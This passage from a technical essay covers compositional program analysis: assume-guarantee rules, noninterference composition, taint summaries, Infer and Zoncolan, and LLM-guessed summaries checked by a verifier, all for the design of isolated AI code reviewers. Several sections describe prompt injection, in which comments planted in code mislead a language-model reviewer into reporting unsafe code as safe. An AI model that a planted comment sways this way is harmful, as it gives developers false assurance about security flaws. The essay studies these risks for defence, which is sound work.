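*Incrementalizing Context-sensitive Analyses for Modularized Programs* (García-Contreras, Morales and Hermenegildo, 2018) describes a related system that analyses one module at a time. When the result for one module changes, the system puts the modules that depend on that result back in a queue to be analysed again. It analyses modules that depend on each other in a loop as a single module. In the paper's experiments, the system was faster than traditional modular analysis even on a first run, with no earlier results to reuse. Systems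 of this kind get their precision by passing results from one part's analysis to another's. Sealed reviewers pass nothing to each other, so they cannot go beyond the first round of analysis.

### When each part relies on the other

In the contract method each part can rely on the others' guarantees while they rely on its own. This seems circular, and sometimes it is. Abadi and Plotkin (1993), in *A Logical View of Composition*, state the simplest version of the rule for two programs, `p1` and `p2`, with guarantees `M1` and `M2`:

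```
p1 satisfies  M2 ⇒ M1
p2 satisfies  M1 ⇒ M2
------------------------------------------------
run together, p1 satisfies M1 and p2 satisfies M2
```

The arrow means "if ... then". The premises are that each program keeps its guarantee if the other does, and the conclusion is that both do. This conclusion does not always follow.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses two tiny programs to show where checking the parts separately fails. One repeatedly copies the variable `d` into `c`, the other repeatedly copies `c` into `d`, and both variables start at 0. If the first program must guarantee that `c` is always 0 and the second that `d` is always 0, each meets its guarantee as long as the other does, and both variables do stay at 0 when the programs run together. If they must instead guarantee that `c` and `d` eventually become 1, each program still meets its guarantee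 if the other does, but together they leave both variables at 0 forever.

The "always 0" guarantees are safety properties, which a program can violate only at a particular moment. One of the two programs would have to break its guarantee first, but it would be doing so while the other still kept its own, which is the condition under which the first program was guaranteed not to fail. The "eventually 1" guarantees are liveness properties, which a program can violate by never doing anything. The same problem could arise if two services each deleted a leaked password only after the other had done so. Each would meet its obligation if the other did, but neither would delete the password first, so it would stay in both.

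Abadi and Lamport use time steps to make precise the argument about which component breaks its guarantee first. They write `E +▷ M` for a component that assumes `E` about its environment and guarantees `M`. For every `n`, if the environment satisfies `E` through step `n`, the component must satisfy `M` through step `n + 1`. If two components each assume what the other guarantees, neither can break its guarantee at step 1, because neither guarantee has been broken before then. The same reasoning applies to step 2 and every later step. Abadi and Lamport credit the first such theorem they know of to Misra and Chandy's 1981 work on processes that send each other messages.

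For safety properties, and leaving out some technical conditions, their general theorem has two requirements:

```
(1)  E ∧ M_1 ∧ ... ∧ M_n  ⇒  E_i        for every i
(2)  E ∧ M_1 ∧ ... ∧ M_n  ⇒  M
```

`E` is what the whole system assumes about the outside world, and `M` is what the system should guarantee. `E_i` and `M_i` are the assumption and guarantee of component `i`, and `∧` means "and". Requirement (1) is that `E` and the components' guarantees together establish every component's assumption. Requirement (2) is that they also establish `M`. If both requirements hold and each component satisfies `E_i +▷ M_i`, then the system satisfies `E +▷ M`.

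The assumptions can be much simpler than the components they describe. One of the paper's examples computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, `a` and `b`. One process subtracts `b` from `a` whenever `a` is larger, and the other subtracts `a` from `b` whenever `b` is larger. In a realistic version, the first process copies `b` before subtracting, so it would subtract an outdated number if `b` changed in between. It is therefore wrong in isolation, but correct if `b` does not change while `a` is larger. The second process meets this assumption, and the proof about the first process needs no other fact about the second.

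The document service fails the test that neither component can be the first to break its guarantee. Suppose the handler guarantees that it never requests a document its user does not own, and the storage module guarantees that it never returns a document to someone who does not own it. Both are safety properties. The storage module keeps its guarantee as long as the handler does. But the handler breaks its guarantee as soon as a user changes the number in a request, even though the storage module has not broken its own. Two reviewers who each reported "safe if the other component is safe" would have given the combiner a circular argument with one false premise.

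Even a correct proof can depend on an unstated assumption. Abadi and Lamport connect two queues that each hold `N` items and try to prove that together they behave as one queue that holds `2N + 1`. The obvious proof fails in one common style of specification because that style allows two components to change their outputs at the same instant. Such a change would break the second queue's assumption about its inputs, and that queue could then output anything. Adding a condition that forbids simultaneous changes makes the proof work.

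Separate proofs may also be unable to establish some true properties. In *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*, Maier proves that if a rule of the type considered there is sound (it never proves anything false), it is incomplete (it leaves some true properties unproved). However, Namjoshi and Trefler give a circular rule that is both sound and complete in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning*, so their rule must fall outside Maier's definition. In practice, the effort of finding suitable assumptions is probably the larger obstacle. As of 1995, Abadi and Lamport had applied their composition theorem only to toy examples, and Lamport later titled a paper on the subject *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*.

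### Security properties that do not compose

These theorems cover properties that someone can check on one run of a program at a time. "No user receives another user's document" is such a property, because a single run can violate it. Many questions about secrecy require comparing several runs. For example, to decide whether Lucy can learn what Heidi is doing, one has to compare what Lucy sees in runs where Heidi does different things.

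The standard formal version of this idea is noninterference. Lecture slides from UC Davis, *Lecture 12, April 24* (2026), define it for a group of users `G` whose commands should not affect what another group, `G'`, can see:

```
proj(s, cs, σ) = proj(s, π(cs), σ)
```

Here `cs` is any sequence of commands, `σ` is the starting state, and `s` is any user in `G'`. The function `π` deletes the commands of `G` from the sequence, and `proj` gives the outputs `s` can see. If Heidi is in `G` and Lucy is in `G'`, Lucy must see the same outputs whether or not Heidi's commands were run. For systems that make random choices, researchers use a looser version, generalized noninterference, in which whatever Lucy sees must be compatible with any inputs Heidi might have entered.

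McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, explains why such properties fall outside Abadi and Lamport's theorems. A system that can show Lucy any output, whatever Heidi does, is secure in this sense, while one that copies Heidi's input to Lucy's screen is not. But every run of the copying system is also a possible run of the secure one, so no single run can show that a system leaks.

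McCullough's *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) showed that two systems can each satisfy generalized noninterference and still leak when connected. In McLean's account of the example, each system receives secret jobs from Heidi and eventually passes each one on. Lucy can send the first system a request to cancel. If a system has no unfinished job at that moment, it may either tell Lucy there is nothing to cancel or stay silent.

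Each system is safe on its own. If Lucy gets the message, Heidi may have sent no jobs, or many jobs that the system has already passed on. If Lucy gets no message, the system may have stayed silent.

Now suppose the two systems are connected in a ring, so that each sends its finished jobs to the other, and the first forwards Lucy's request to the second. Once Heidi has sent a job, it circulates forever, and one of the systems always has it. They can no longer both report that there is nothing to cancel, so if Lucy gets that message from both, she knows that Heidi has sent no jobs.

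McLean also calculates how much the ring can leak. Suppose a system with no unfinished job sends the message half the time, and both systems are fast enough that neither leaks anything on its own.

| What Lucy receives | Heidi sent nothing | Heidi sent a job |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 25% | 50% |
| A message from the first system only | 25% | 25% |
| A message from the second system only | 25% | 25% |
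| Messages from both | 25% | 0% |

A malicious program on Heidi's side could use this difference to signal to Lucy by choosing whether to send a job. McLean puts the rate at about a sixth of a bit per symbol. The combined system leaks even though neither component does on its own, so a reviewer of either component would have had no leak to report.

One repair is to require a stronger property of each component. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) proposed restrictiveness, which a combined system has whenever all its components have it. McLean traced the failure in the ring to feedback. Generalized noninterference still holds when one system only feeds the next, but not in general when the second also sends something back. McLean proposed separability, which requires everything Heidi's side can do to be compatible with everything Lucy's side can do. Separability holds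 even with feedback, but it suits only systems in which Lucy's actions never affect Heidi's side. It would rule out sending a log of Lucy's actions over a secret channel to an administrator with higher clearance.

Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, derived many of these results from a single lemma and used it to find a weaker property that the whole system still has if every component has it, however the components are connected. Mantel also showed that an untrusted program can handle secrets without verification if it cannot directly do anything that a low-level user can observe. For some of the properties, including generalized noninterference, the program must also accept every input at any time. The components that need careful review are those that both handle secrets and produce visible output, and Mantel recommends having as few of them as possible.

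These problems also affect tools available today. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld found in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that two programs can each satisfy the form of noninterference enforced by practical tools such as Jif, JSFlow and SPARK Examiner, yet form an insecure system when they run in parallel. Contracts can help here too. Murray uses them in *General Rely-Guarantee Reasoning for Concurrent, Value-Dependent Noninterference* to derive the confidentiality of a whole system from proofs about its components.

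### What a sealed AI reviewer can prove

An isolated reviewer that returns only a verdict could prove something about the whole program only by the worst-case method, treating every input from another component as potentially hostile and every claim about another component as unproven. This would produce false alarms, and developers would soon ask for fewer of them. A reviewer that then guessed which alarms mattered would no longer be sound.

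All of these methods need a sound result for each part, which a language model does not provide. Even with perfect contracts, clean reports from language-model reviewers are evidence of safety but do not prove it. Conventional analysers can provide sound results for some properties, and planted comments do not affect an analyser that discards comments before analysis. But someone has to formally state the rules for them to check, such as who may read which document.

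Contracts are compatible with sealed review in principle. If trusted people write the contracts before the review, each reviewer can read them all, and no untrusted text has to pass between components. Each reviewer would check whether its component meets its contract and report any assumption that the contracts do not cover. A comment such as "callers have already checked ownership" would go on the list of assumptions, and the combiner would look for a component that guarantees it. This would also weaken one type of prompt injection, because a planted claim about another component would have no effect until the combiner found a matching guarantee. A planted claim about the reviewer's own component could still mislead that reviewer.

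Few projects have contracts this complete, and a contract submitted with code from an unknown contributor is as untrusted as the code itself. Reviewers may also fail to notice their own assumptions. The programmer who left the null check out of the Linux driver presumably assumed, without thinking about it, that the helper function could not fail, and a reviewer who shared that belief would not list it as an assumption.

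The contracts must also cover every way one component can affect another. A contract about function calls does not cover one component overwriting another's memory, which is possible in C when both run in the same process. It also does not cover a build setting like the one that moved Facebook's layout code to background threads. Separate services that communicate only through messages come closer to meeting this condition than files in one program do. An attacker who knows the contracts can look for an interaction they leave out.

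A successful injection also does more damage when reviewers rely on contracts. In the worst-case method, no component's result depends on another's, so fooling one reviewer invalidates only that reviewer's verdict. Suppose instead that the document service's contract requires callers to check ownership, and a planted comment convinces the handler's reviewer that the handler does so. The storage module's reviewer never sees the comment, reasons correctly from the contract, and reports no problem. Both reports are then worthless, as is the report on every other component that relied on the handler's guarantee.

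## What can a summary of a component carry, and what does it lose?

Few projects have complete contracts, which state how a component should behave, but a tool or a reviewer can summarize what a component does from its code alone. *Abstracting Denotational Interpreters* (Graf, Peyton Jones and Keidel, 2024) defines a summary as a finite and therefore approximate description. In its example, a function `k` takes two arguments and returns the first. A compiler that removes unused code needs only a record of which arguments `k` uses, so its summary of `k` is "first used, second not used". When another module calls `k`, the compiler can drop the second argument without examining `k`'s definition. The summary does not record that `k` returns its first argument, because the compiler doesn't need that fact to remove unused code.

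A summary of a component carries more information than a bare verdict but less than the code. Isolated reviewers that pass on summaries can find a flaw that spans components only if the summaries include the facts needed to establish it.

### Procedures as functions

Sharir and Pnueli (1978), in *Two Approaches to Interprocedural Data Flow Analysis*, treat a procedure as one large operation. Its summary is a function that takes the facts that hold when the procedure starts and returns the facts that hold when it ends. For a procedure `p` and a point `n` inside it, they compute:

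```
φ_p(entry) = identity
φ_p(n)     = the merger, over every step m → n, of  h(m → n) ∘ φ_p(m)
```

Here `h` is the effect of the step, which comes from the statement itself unless the step is a call to another procedure `q`, in which case it is `φ_q(exit)`, the summary of `q`. If procedures call each other in a circle, the analyser solves the equations iteratively, as it does for a loop.

In one example, a program computes `a*b`, calls a procedure, then computes `a*b` again. The procedure either returns at once or changes `a`, calls itself and recomputes the product. An analyser that recorded only "this procedure changes `a`" would treat the old product as out of date after the call. A summary function can record that if the product is up to date when the procedure starts, it is also up to date when the procedure ends, so the program can skip the second computation.

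The standard for judging summaries is an analysis of every valid calling path, a route through the program on which each procedure returns to the place that called it. Recursion can make the number of these paths infinite. Sharir and Pnueli prove that summaries give exactly the same result as analysing all of them if the set of possible descriptions is finite and every step is distributive. A step is distributive if merging two sets of facts before it gives the same result as merging them after it.

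The proof of "exactly the same" assumes that no two names refer to the same memory and that no variable holds a procedure. Valid paths also include some that the program can never take, for example because two `if` conditions contradict each other, and no algorithm can identify all of these.

The first condition matters in practice. Suppose a procedure may add 1 to a number, call itself, and then subtract 1. An analyser that tabulates the result for each starting value never finishes, because each level of recursion adds a new value to the table. An analyser that works with formulas finds after two rounds that the procedure leaves the number unchanged. But Sharir and Pnueli also give a slightly altered procedure on which the formula method never finishes.

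### A taint summary worked by hand

In 1995, Reps, Horwitz and Sagiv, in *Precise Interprocedural Dataflow Analysis via Graph Reachability*, found an efficient way to compute such summaries for a large class of problems. They called the class IFDS, for interprocedural, finite, distributive, subset. The analyser works with a finite set `D` of possible facts, such as "variable `x` is tainted", and every step must satisfy:

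```
f(X ∪ Y) = f(X) ∪ f(Y)
```

As a result, each fact after a step depends on at most one fact before it, so an analyser can represent the step as a set of arrows from old facts to new ones. Facts that depend on nothing get arrows from a special starting point. With `D` facts, there are at most `(D+1)²` arrows. Combining two steps in a row gives another set of arrows within the same limit, so the summary of a thousand-statement procedure has the same maximum size as the summary of one statement.

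In this example, the sinks are the two shell commands:

```python
# util.py
def pick(a, b):
    log(b)
    return a.strip()

# export.py
def export(request):
    name  = request.params["name"]     # source
    title = pick("report", name)       # first call
    path  = pick(name, "report")       # second call
    run_shell("zip " + title)
    run_shell("zip " + path)
```

1. Inside `pick`, text from `a` reaches the result, because removing the surrounding spaces leaves the rest of the text intact. Text from `b` goes only to the log. The summary is the single arrow `a → result`.
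2. In `export`, the source makes `name` tainted.
3. The first call passes `name` as `b`. No arrow leads from `b` to the result, so `title` is clean.
4. The second call passes `name` as `a`. The algorithm adds a *summary edge*, an arrow that leads straight from `name` before the call to `path` after it.
5. The first shell command is safe, and the second lets an attacker run commands of their own.

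A cruder analysis that treats calls and returns as ordinary jumps could enter `pick` from the second call with a tainted `a`, return to the first call, and wrongly mark `title` as tainted. A summary edge prevents this by connecting each call only to its own return.

For problems of this class, the algorithm finds a fact at a given point exactly when some valid path produces it. Its worst-case running time is proportional to `E × D³`, where `E` is the number of steps in the program's flow graph and `D` is the number of facts. In that case, doubling the number of facts multiplies the time by eight, while doubling the size of the program with the same facts only doubles it. The algorithm usually runs faster than this because most statements affect only a few facts.

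Reps and colleagues tested the method on four C programs of 897 to 2,388 lines, looking for variables that a program might use before setting them. On one program it reported 11 suspicious uses, compared with 127 for the cruder analysis. On another, the counts were 767 and 775. The method took 1.3 to 3.4 times as long as the cruder analysis. The prototype did not account for the possibility that two pointers refer to the same memory.

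The distributive condition excludes some flaws that matter for isolated review. Suppose a command is dangerous only if an attacker controls both the program it runs and the file it opens. Neither fact alone makes the command dangerous, so an arrow from a single fact can't represent the flaw. An analyst can flag the command when either fact holds, which causes false alarms, or define each pair of facts as a new fact. But the number of pairs grows with `D²`, so the worst-case running time grows with `D⁶`.

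### Infer and Zoncolan

Infer's summaries can express more than arrows. Each one pairs a condition that must hold before a method runs with a condition that holds afterwards. Facebook published simplified versions for the DuckDuckGo bug, in which one method passes a possibly null item from a database method to a display method:

```
selectFeedById(id)
    before:  this.db is a valid object
    after:   the result is null,  OR  the result is a valid object

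feedItemSelected(feedObject)
    before:  feedObject is a valid object
```

To analyse the third method, Infer checks both possible results of `selectFeedById`. A valid object meets the display method's condition but null does not, and Infer reports the error without rereading either method's code. It computes each summary without looking at the method's callers, so three sealed reviewers could have found this bug by filling in similar forms. They would still have needed to work in a set order, or to have a combiner put the forms together, because the third method's behaviour depends on the other two.

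Infer's full summaries also store the steps that lead to each result. In the DuckDuckGo case, Infer used these steps to give the developer an 18-step explanation. A combiner that received only the conditions could report the flaw but would provide little evidence to convince a doubtful programmer.

Summaries also save time. Infer took 22 minutes and 20 seconds to analyse all of OpenSSL, over 300,000 lines, on one processor. After a programmer fixed one file, Infer needed 41 seconds to translate and analyse the change. On Facebook's own tens of millions of lines of code, it took 15 minutes on average to check a code change, while a whole-program run could take more than an hour. The speed had a large effect on whether developers used the results. They fixed over 70% of the bugs Infer reported in code review comments, but almost none when the same analysis ran overnight and produced a list.

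Facebook built a second tool, Zoncolan, to find security flaws by taint analysis. It covers more than 100 million lines of Hack, Facebook's version of PHP, in under 30 minutes on a 24-core server. Zoncolan maps which methods may call which, then analyses many methods in parallel. It prevents flaws like one in which a web page built a form's address from a member number in the request. An attacker who supplied `../../users/delete_user/` as the number could turn a form for adding a group member into one that deleted the user's account.

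Zoncolan detected 43.3% of the severe security bugs found at Facebook, more than either manual security reviews or reports from outside researchers. Engineers acted on about 80% of its reports. After more than two years of use, Facebook knew of about 11 bugs that Zoncolan should have caught but missed, some because of errors in the tool.

This is good evidence that an analyser can use summaries to find cross-component flaws in very large programs, but only for kinds of flaw that somebody has already described. Facebook's engineers designed Zoncolan by going through past severe bugs and asking how an analyser could have caught each one. The 11 misses include only bugs that people later found by other means and that fall in categories Zoncolan covers, so a severe bug of another kind would not count as a miss.

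### What a summary leaves out

The document service has a different kind of flaw. A taint summary of `load` correctly records that the document number reaches the database query and that the query's data reaches the result. Both facts would still hold if `load` checked ownership before running the query, so the flawed and repaired versions have the same summary, and no combiner could use it to tell the two versions apart. Someone would first have to add the ownership check to the summary's vocabulary, for example by declaring that a document number stops being tainted once the program has confirmed who owns the document.

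A taint summary can also omit information that a program reveals through which branch it takes. *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds, 2026) describes a method that returns a fixed error message if a web request is empty and nothing otherwise. The paper's analysis concludes that no data from the request reaches the result, because both possible results are constants. Yet the caller can tell from the result whether the request was empty. Malicious code could leak a password this way, one bit at a time. Some analyses track such *implicit flows*, but the one in this paper does not.

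A component's summary can also lose the effects of callbacks, which are functions that one component passes to another to run. Kishor and colleagues give the example of a function `f` that receives another function `g` and runs it. If `g` copies data from `x` to `y`, running `f` moves that data, even though neither `x` nor `y` appears among `f`'s inputs and outputs. A reviewer of `f` can record that it runs whatever function it receives, but the effect depends on which function the caller passes.

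Summaries also have trouble with aliasing, where two names refer to the same object:

```python
def save(a, b, secret):
    a.text = secret
    return b.text
```

The function returns the secret only when a caller passes the same object as both `a` and `b`. A sound summary must either include a flow from `secret` to the result, which causes false alarms for most callers, or add a condition about whether `a` and `b` are the same object.

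More generally, a summary written without the callers has to cover every way they might use the procedure. *Hybrid Inlining* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a procedure `foo` receives two objects and passes the second to the first object's method `poly`. Class `Y` has a version of `poly` that returns the object it receives, and class `Z` has one that creates a new object, so a summary of `foo` has to allow both results. One caller always uses `Y` and another always uses `Z`, but an analyser that relies on this summary cannot prove that the first caller gets its second object back.

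A summary could list the cases separately, but the list can grow very quickly. With ten versions of `poly` and two such calls, there are 100 combinations. Hybrid inlining leaves the undecided call in the summary as a placeholder and passes it up to the caller. Once the analyser reaches a caller that fixes the class, it resolves the call and stops passing it on. The analyser summarises everything else in `foo` only once. Liu and colleagues found that, compared with an analysis that ignored calling context, hybrid inlining took 65% longer on a standard set of Java programs and only 1% longer on large industrial programs.

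Sealed reviewers could use the same remedy, but a placeholder is a piece of the component's code, so some of the attacker's code would leave the component. An ordinary program could first replace all names and strings with neutral labels.

### How long must a summary be?

Adding facts to the vocabulary makes summaries longer, and for some flaws they cannot be kept short. Suppose the document service has `n` folders. Code in component A makes a set `S` of them public, and code in component B stores private documents in a set `T`. The program has a flaw exactly when some folder is in both sets. Checking for such a folder is the set-disjointness problem from communication complexity, which studies how much information separate parties must exchange to answer a question.

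There are `2ⁿ` possible sets `S`. If A's summary has fewer than `n` bits, there are fewer than `2ⁿ` possible summaries, so two different sets, `S` and `S′`, must have the same summary. Some folder `x` is in only one of these sets. If B stores private documents only in `x`, the program is flawed with one of A's two sets and safe with the other. The combiner receives the same summary in both cases, so it gives the wrong answer in one of them, even if it can read all of B's code.

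Letting the reviewers exchange messages does not remove the limit. Suppose that B's private folders are exactly those A keeps private. There are `2ⁿ` such safe programs, one for each `S`. If two of them led to the same exchange of messages, swapping their B components would lead to that exchange too, and the combiner would judge both swapped programs safe. But at least one of them has a folder that is both public and private. Each of these safe programs therefore needs its own exchange, which takes at least `n` bits. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger, and later Razborov with a simpler proof, showed that the number of bits still grows in proportion to `n` if the reviewers may make random choices and occasionally err.

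With 10,000 folders, A's summary needs 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, to be right in every case. A verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" is one bit. If A can make only 20 folders public, listing their numbers takes 280 bits, and no fixed-length summary can identify them in fewer than 205.

These are small amounts of data, and a list is a practical summary when the question is known in advance. But A's reviewer may not know that folders matter to B. Without the question, the reviewer would also have to list the ports that A opens, the settings it changes, the files it writes and anything else another component might depend on. A summary that covered every possible question would be almost as long as the code, and it would give an attacker more room to pass text or false claims to the combiner.

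### Guess and check

Computing a good summary can take a long time, and writing one by hand is tedious. A third method is to guess a summary by any convenient means and then verify it against the code. *Effect Summaries for Thread-Modular Analysis* (Holík, Meyer and colleagues, 2017) uses this method for data structures that several threads share without locks.

To add an item to a shared stack, for example, a thread copies the pointer to the top, prepares the new item, and then updates the pointer only if no other thread has changed it in the meantime. Programmers intend this sequence to work as one indivisible step. Holík and colleagues' tool guesses that it does, and writes a summary of a few lines on that basis. The guess may be wrong, so the tool checks:

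```
Effects(M ∥ Q*)  ⊆  Effects(Q*)
```

`M` is the real code of one method, `Q*` is any number of repetitions of the guessed summaries, and `∥` means they run at the same time. The check passes if the summaries could also have done everything `M` does to shared memory. It can use the guessed summaries to verify themselves without circularity because Abadi and Lamport's argument about the first broken guarantee applies here too. If a real method did something the summaries don't cover, the check would include the first such step and fail.

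If the check fails, the tool gives no verdict, so a bad guess can waste time but cannot lead to a false proof. The method was up to a hundred times faster than the researchers' earlier tool, although they could not find a suitable summary for one queue.

Guess-and-check suits language models well, because they are good at guessing and the proof does not depend on trusting them. Kishor and colleagues ask a model for a taint summary of a method in the Go programming language, then try to prove it. One of their examples, `ProcessReq`, reads a web request, writes it to a log and returns an error if the request is empty. The model proposes a single flow, from the request to the log. The checker then works as follows:

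1. It lists every flow that the method's inputs and outputs would allow and subtracts the one in the summary. Three remain: from the request to the result, from the log to the result, and from the log to the request. The summary is sound only if none of them can occur.
2. It finds that the result is always a constant, which rules out the first two, given that the method ignores implicit flows.
3. It cannot rule out the third immediately, so it looks at which procedures `ProcessReq` calls and works out the loosest summaries of them that would still prevent this flow.
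4. For the complicated procedure that parses the request, the loosest summary is "anything may flow anywhere", which needs no proof. For the procedure that writes the log, it is enough to show that nothing in the procedure changes the request, and a simple analysis confirms this.

The checker thus looks only for flows missing from the summary, without analysing how data flows through the parser. A summary that includes unnecessary flows passes the check but causes false alarms later.

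In tests on six Go projects, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, wrote 97 summaries covering 2,535 methods. The checker proved the summaries sound for 93% of the methods. For another 2%, it found no missing flow, but the code used features that could invalidate the proof. It did not prove the summaries sound for the remaining 5%, though they may still be. Without the summaries, the taint analysis timed out after 30 minutes on three projects. With them, checking the summaries and running the analysis took at most about three and a half minutes per project and produced no new false alarms.

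The 93% figure mostly does not measure how well the model identified precise flows. For over 2,000 of the methods, the model's summary was "anything may flow anywhere", which is automatically sound. That summary was often sensible, as in the parser example. The lack of new false alarms is better evidence that the model gave precise summaries where they were needed.

Isolated review benefits from separating the model that guesses a summary from the program that checks it. A planted comment might lead the model to leave a dangerous flow out of its summary, but the checker ignores comments, so the proof of that summary should fail. The checker needs the code of every procedure that the summarized method calls, including those in other components. Giving it that code is safe because it is an ordinary program that does not follow instructions written in English, and the model can remain isolated.

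The proof still depends on the program being free of data races, and it does not cover code that manipulates memory in unsafe ways or inspects its own structure while running. The format excludes callbacks and global variables. A proof also applies only to the version of the program that was checked, so the checker has to run again after every change.

*Agentic Interpretation* (2026) points out the more basic limit that many useful questions have no checker. For example, an analyst may want to know whether an outside parser is safe, or whether a newly disclosed vulnerability affects the version in use.

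### Summaries without a proof

In most recent tools, language models supply all or part of the summaries, and nothing proves that their output is correct. Some models supply definitions that a conventional analyser lacks. According to *Boosting Pointer Analysis With LLM-Enhanced Allocation Function Detection* (2025), the tools LATTE and IRIS use them to identify sources and sinks in third-party libraries. *Mystra* (2026) notes that researchers have also begun to use language models to generate taint rules for CodeQL, a widely used code analyser. If a model misses a sink, the analyser misses every flow into it, however accurately it tracks the data.

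Other tools let the model judge the flaw as well. *VULSOLVER* (2025) has a model summarise the procedures that a piece of code calls, then gives another query the caller's code with those summaries in place of the procedures. A sealed reviewer with summaries would do something close to this. Whether it is better to let the model judge the flaw may depend on the model. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) examined false alarms from both kinds of tool. With stronger models, errors about the role of particular points in the program fell in tools where the model only identified what library functions do and a conventional analysis did the rest. The same errors rose substantially in tools where the model judged the vulnerable paths itself, although some other errors fell.

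*FM-Agent* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) uses conditions written in ordinary English, which can express rules that a taint summary cannot. A language model writes the conditions that should hold before and after each function runs, then reasons through the function's code to check whether it meets them. If the code seems to violate a condition, the system generates tests and reports a bug only when a test triggers it. FM-Agent found 522 new bugs in programs of 11,000 to 143,000 lines, taking no more than two days on each program, even though the developers had already used tests and AI code review. The tests screen out false alarms, but nothing in the system catches a bug that the model overlooks.

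The paper also shows that a summary of faulty code can describe the fault as intended behaviour. A C compiler written by an AI system had a function that recognised the language's reserved words. To save time, the function first rejected any word whose first letter was not on a list of 16. The list omitted "n", so the function rejected the valid word `nullptr`. When a model wrote conditions from this function's code alone, it included the faulty list as intended behaviour, and no later check against those conditions could have found the bug. Ding and colleagues therefore have the model also read the functions that call a given function and work out from those callers what the function should do. The conditions written this way left out the faulty restriction, and the system found the bug.

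The same comparison would be possible if each sealed reviewer also wrote down what its component requires of the procedures it calls. In the document service, the combiner would then have two incompatible descriptions of `load`, one from each side of the call, and the disagreement would show it where to look.

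## Does seeing the whole program guarantee finding the flaw?

Any summary can leave out the one fact that matters, so an alternative is to have an analyser work on all the code at once. This is enough for the document service, since anyone who reads both files can see that neither checks ownership. It guarantees much less in larger programs, because no general method can answer some questions about a whole program, and today's tools and models ignore much of the code they can access.

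### Why no analysis can be exact

In this example, one function returns the first item of a pair, and two calls use it:

```python
def first(pair):
    return pair[0]

x = first((secret, "hello"))     # call A
y = first(("hello", secret))     # call B
```

Only `x` receives the secret. To show this, an analyser has to track both which slot of the pair holds the secret and which call `first` returns to. An analyser that ignores slots will wrongly conclude that the secret reaches `y` through call B, and one that ignores calls will wrongly conclude that the secret goes in at call A and comes out at call B.

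Both kinds of tracking amount to matching brackets. Putting a value into slot 0 opens the bracket `(0`, and taking it out closes it with `)0`. Entering `first` from call A opens `[A`, and returning to call A closes it with `]A`.

```
secret → x      (0  [A  )0  ]A      both kinds match
secret → y      (1  [B  )0  ]B      wrong slot
secret → y      (0  [A  )0  ]B      wrong call
```

On the first path the two kinds of bracket overlap, which is allowed as long as each kind matches by itself. Reps (2000), in *Undecidability of Context-Sensitive Data-Dependence Analysis*, proved that no algorithm can track both kinds exactly in every program. Zhang and Su (2017), in *Context-Sensitive Data-Dependence Analysis via Linear Conjunctive Language Reachability*, describe the difficulty as one of interleaved brackets. Matching one kind requires a stack, a list of open brackets in which the last one opened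 is the first one closed. Matching two kinds that overlap freely requires two stacks, and a machine with two stacks can carry out any computation. Deciding whether a valid path exists is then as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no algorithm can do in general. The example is easy because its stacks stay small, but recursion and nested data can make them grow without limit.

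Reps's result rules out an exact analysis, but an analyser can still be sound if, for example, it tracks calls exactly and treats data structures loosely, though this produces false alarms. Other features of programs impose similar limits. *The undecidability of aliasing* gives simpler proofs of Landi's 1992 result that no algorithm can always work out which names refer to the same memory. *Context-sensitive synchronization-sensitive analysis is undecidable* covers programs whose threads wait for one another. These limits apply just as much to an analyser that sees only one component, so they don't favour isolation.

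### What whole-program tools skip

In practice, most whole-program tools give up soundness as well. The 2015 manifesto *In Defense of Soundiness* reports that its writers knew of no realistic whole-program tool that did not make deliberately unsound choices. The usual reason is a handful of language features that hide what a program will do until it runs. With reflection, for example, a program can look up a function by name:

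```python
action = config["document_action"]       # normally "load"
result = getattr(storage, action)(doc_id, user)
```

If the document service's handler were written this way, its code would no longer show which storage function it calls. A sound analyser would have to assume that the call could reach any function in the storage module. JavaScript's `eval`, which runs text as code, is worse, because the text could do anything. Assumptions this broad produce so many possible behaviours that the analysis becomes slow and its reports useless. Many tools therefore treat `eval` as doing nothing unless they can work out its text in advance. They also tend to ignore code that a program loads while running, and native libraries, which are already compiled.

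The manifesto calls an analysis *soundy* if it covers all possible behaviours of most language features but deliberately omits a few features that experts know are left out. The omissions can be large. Few big JavaScript programs avoid `eval`, and an analysis of the programming environment Eclipse would probably miss most of the program if it ignored reflection.

The manifesto defends this compromise by arguing that unsound bug finders are still useful. That is reasonable for accidental bugs, but an attacker who knows which features a tool skips can use one of those features to connect two components. A language model might do better, since it can open the configuration file and see that `action` is normally "load", but it isn't guaranteed to check.

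### Where does the program end?

A repository seldom contains the whole program. The document service would import a login library and a database driver, which import other packages, and its repository might list only their names and versions. Build scripts can download files, generate code and choose which parts to compile. If the database's own settings enforced ownership through permissions on each row, the missing check in `load` would be harmless, but the two Python files wouldn't show that. Someone therefore has to decide how far beyond the repository the reviewer should look.

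A repository can also contain code that a given copy of the program leaves out. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* describes a false alarm in the text editor Vim, which has two versions of a function that removes a scroll bar, one for Windows and one for the Haiku operating system. No copy of Vim includes both. A language model that could see both versions matched one call to the Haiku version and the next to the Windows version, then reported a flaw on a path that no copy of Vim can follow.

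### Cheaper repeat runs

Like summaries, reusing the results of an earlier whole-program run saves time. In *Interactive Abstract Interpretation*, Erhard, Saan and colleagues (2022) do this in Goblint, an analyser for multithreaded C programs. Goblint represents a program as a system of equations, much as Cousot and Cousot do, and records which results influenced which others as it solves them. When a programmer edits a function, Goblint discards the results for that function and any that depended on them, and keeps the rest. In a more cautious mode, it first reanalyses only the edited function, and leaves the callers alone if the function's result has not changed.

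Reusing earlier results can make an analysis less precise. Suppose a shared variable starts at 0 and a thread sets it to 1, so the analyser records 0 and 1 as possible values. If a programmer changes the 1 to a 2 and the analyser adds the new value to the old record, the record still includes 1, which the program can no longer produce. The result is still sound but could cause a false alarm. Goblint can avoid this by clearing the record for such variables and collecting their values again. According to Erhard and colleagues, reanalysis after a small change takes a fraction of the time of a full run and keeps most of the precision.

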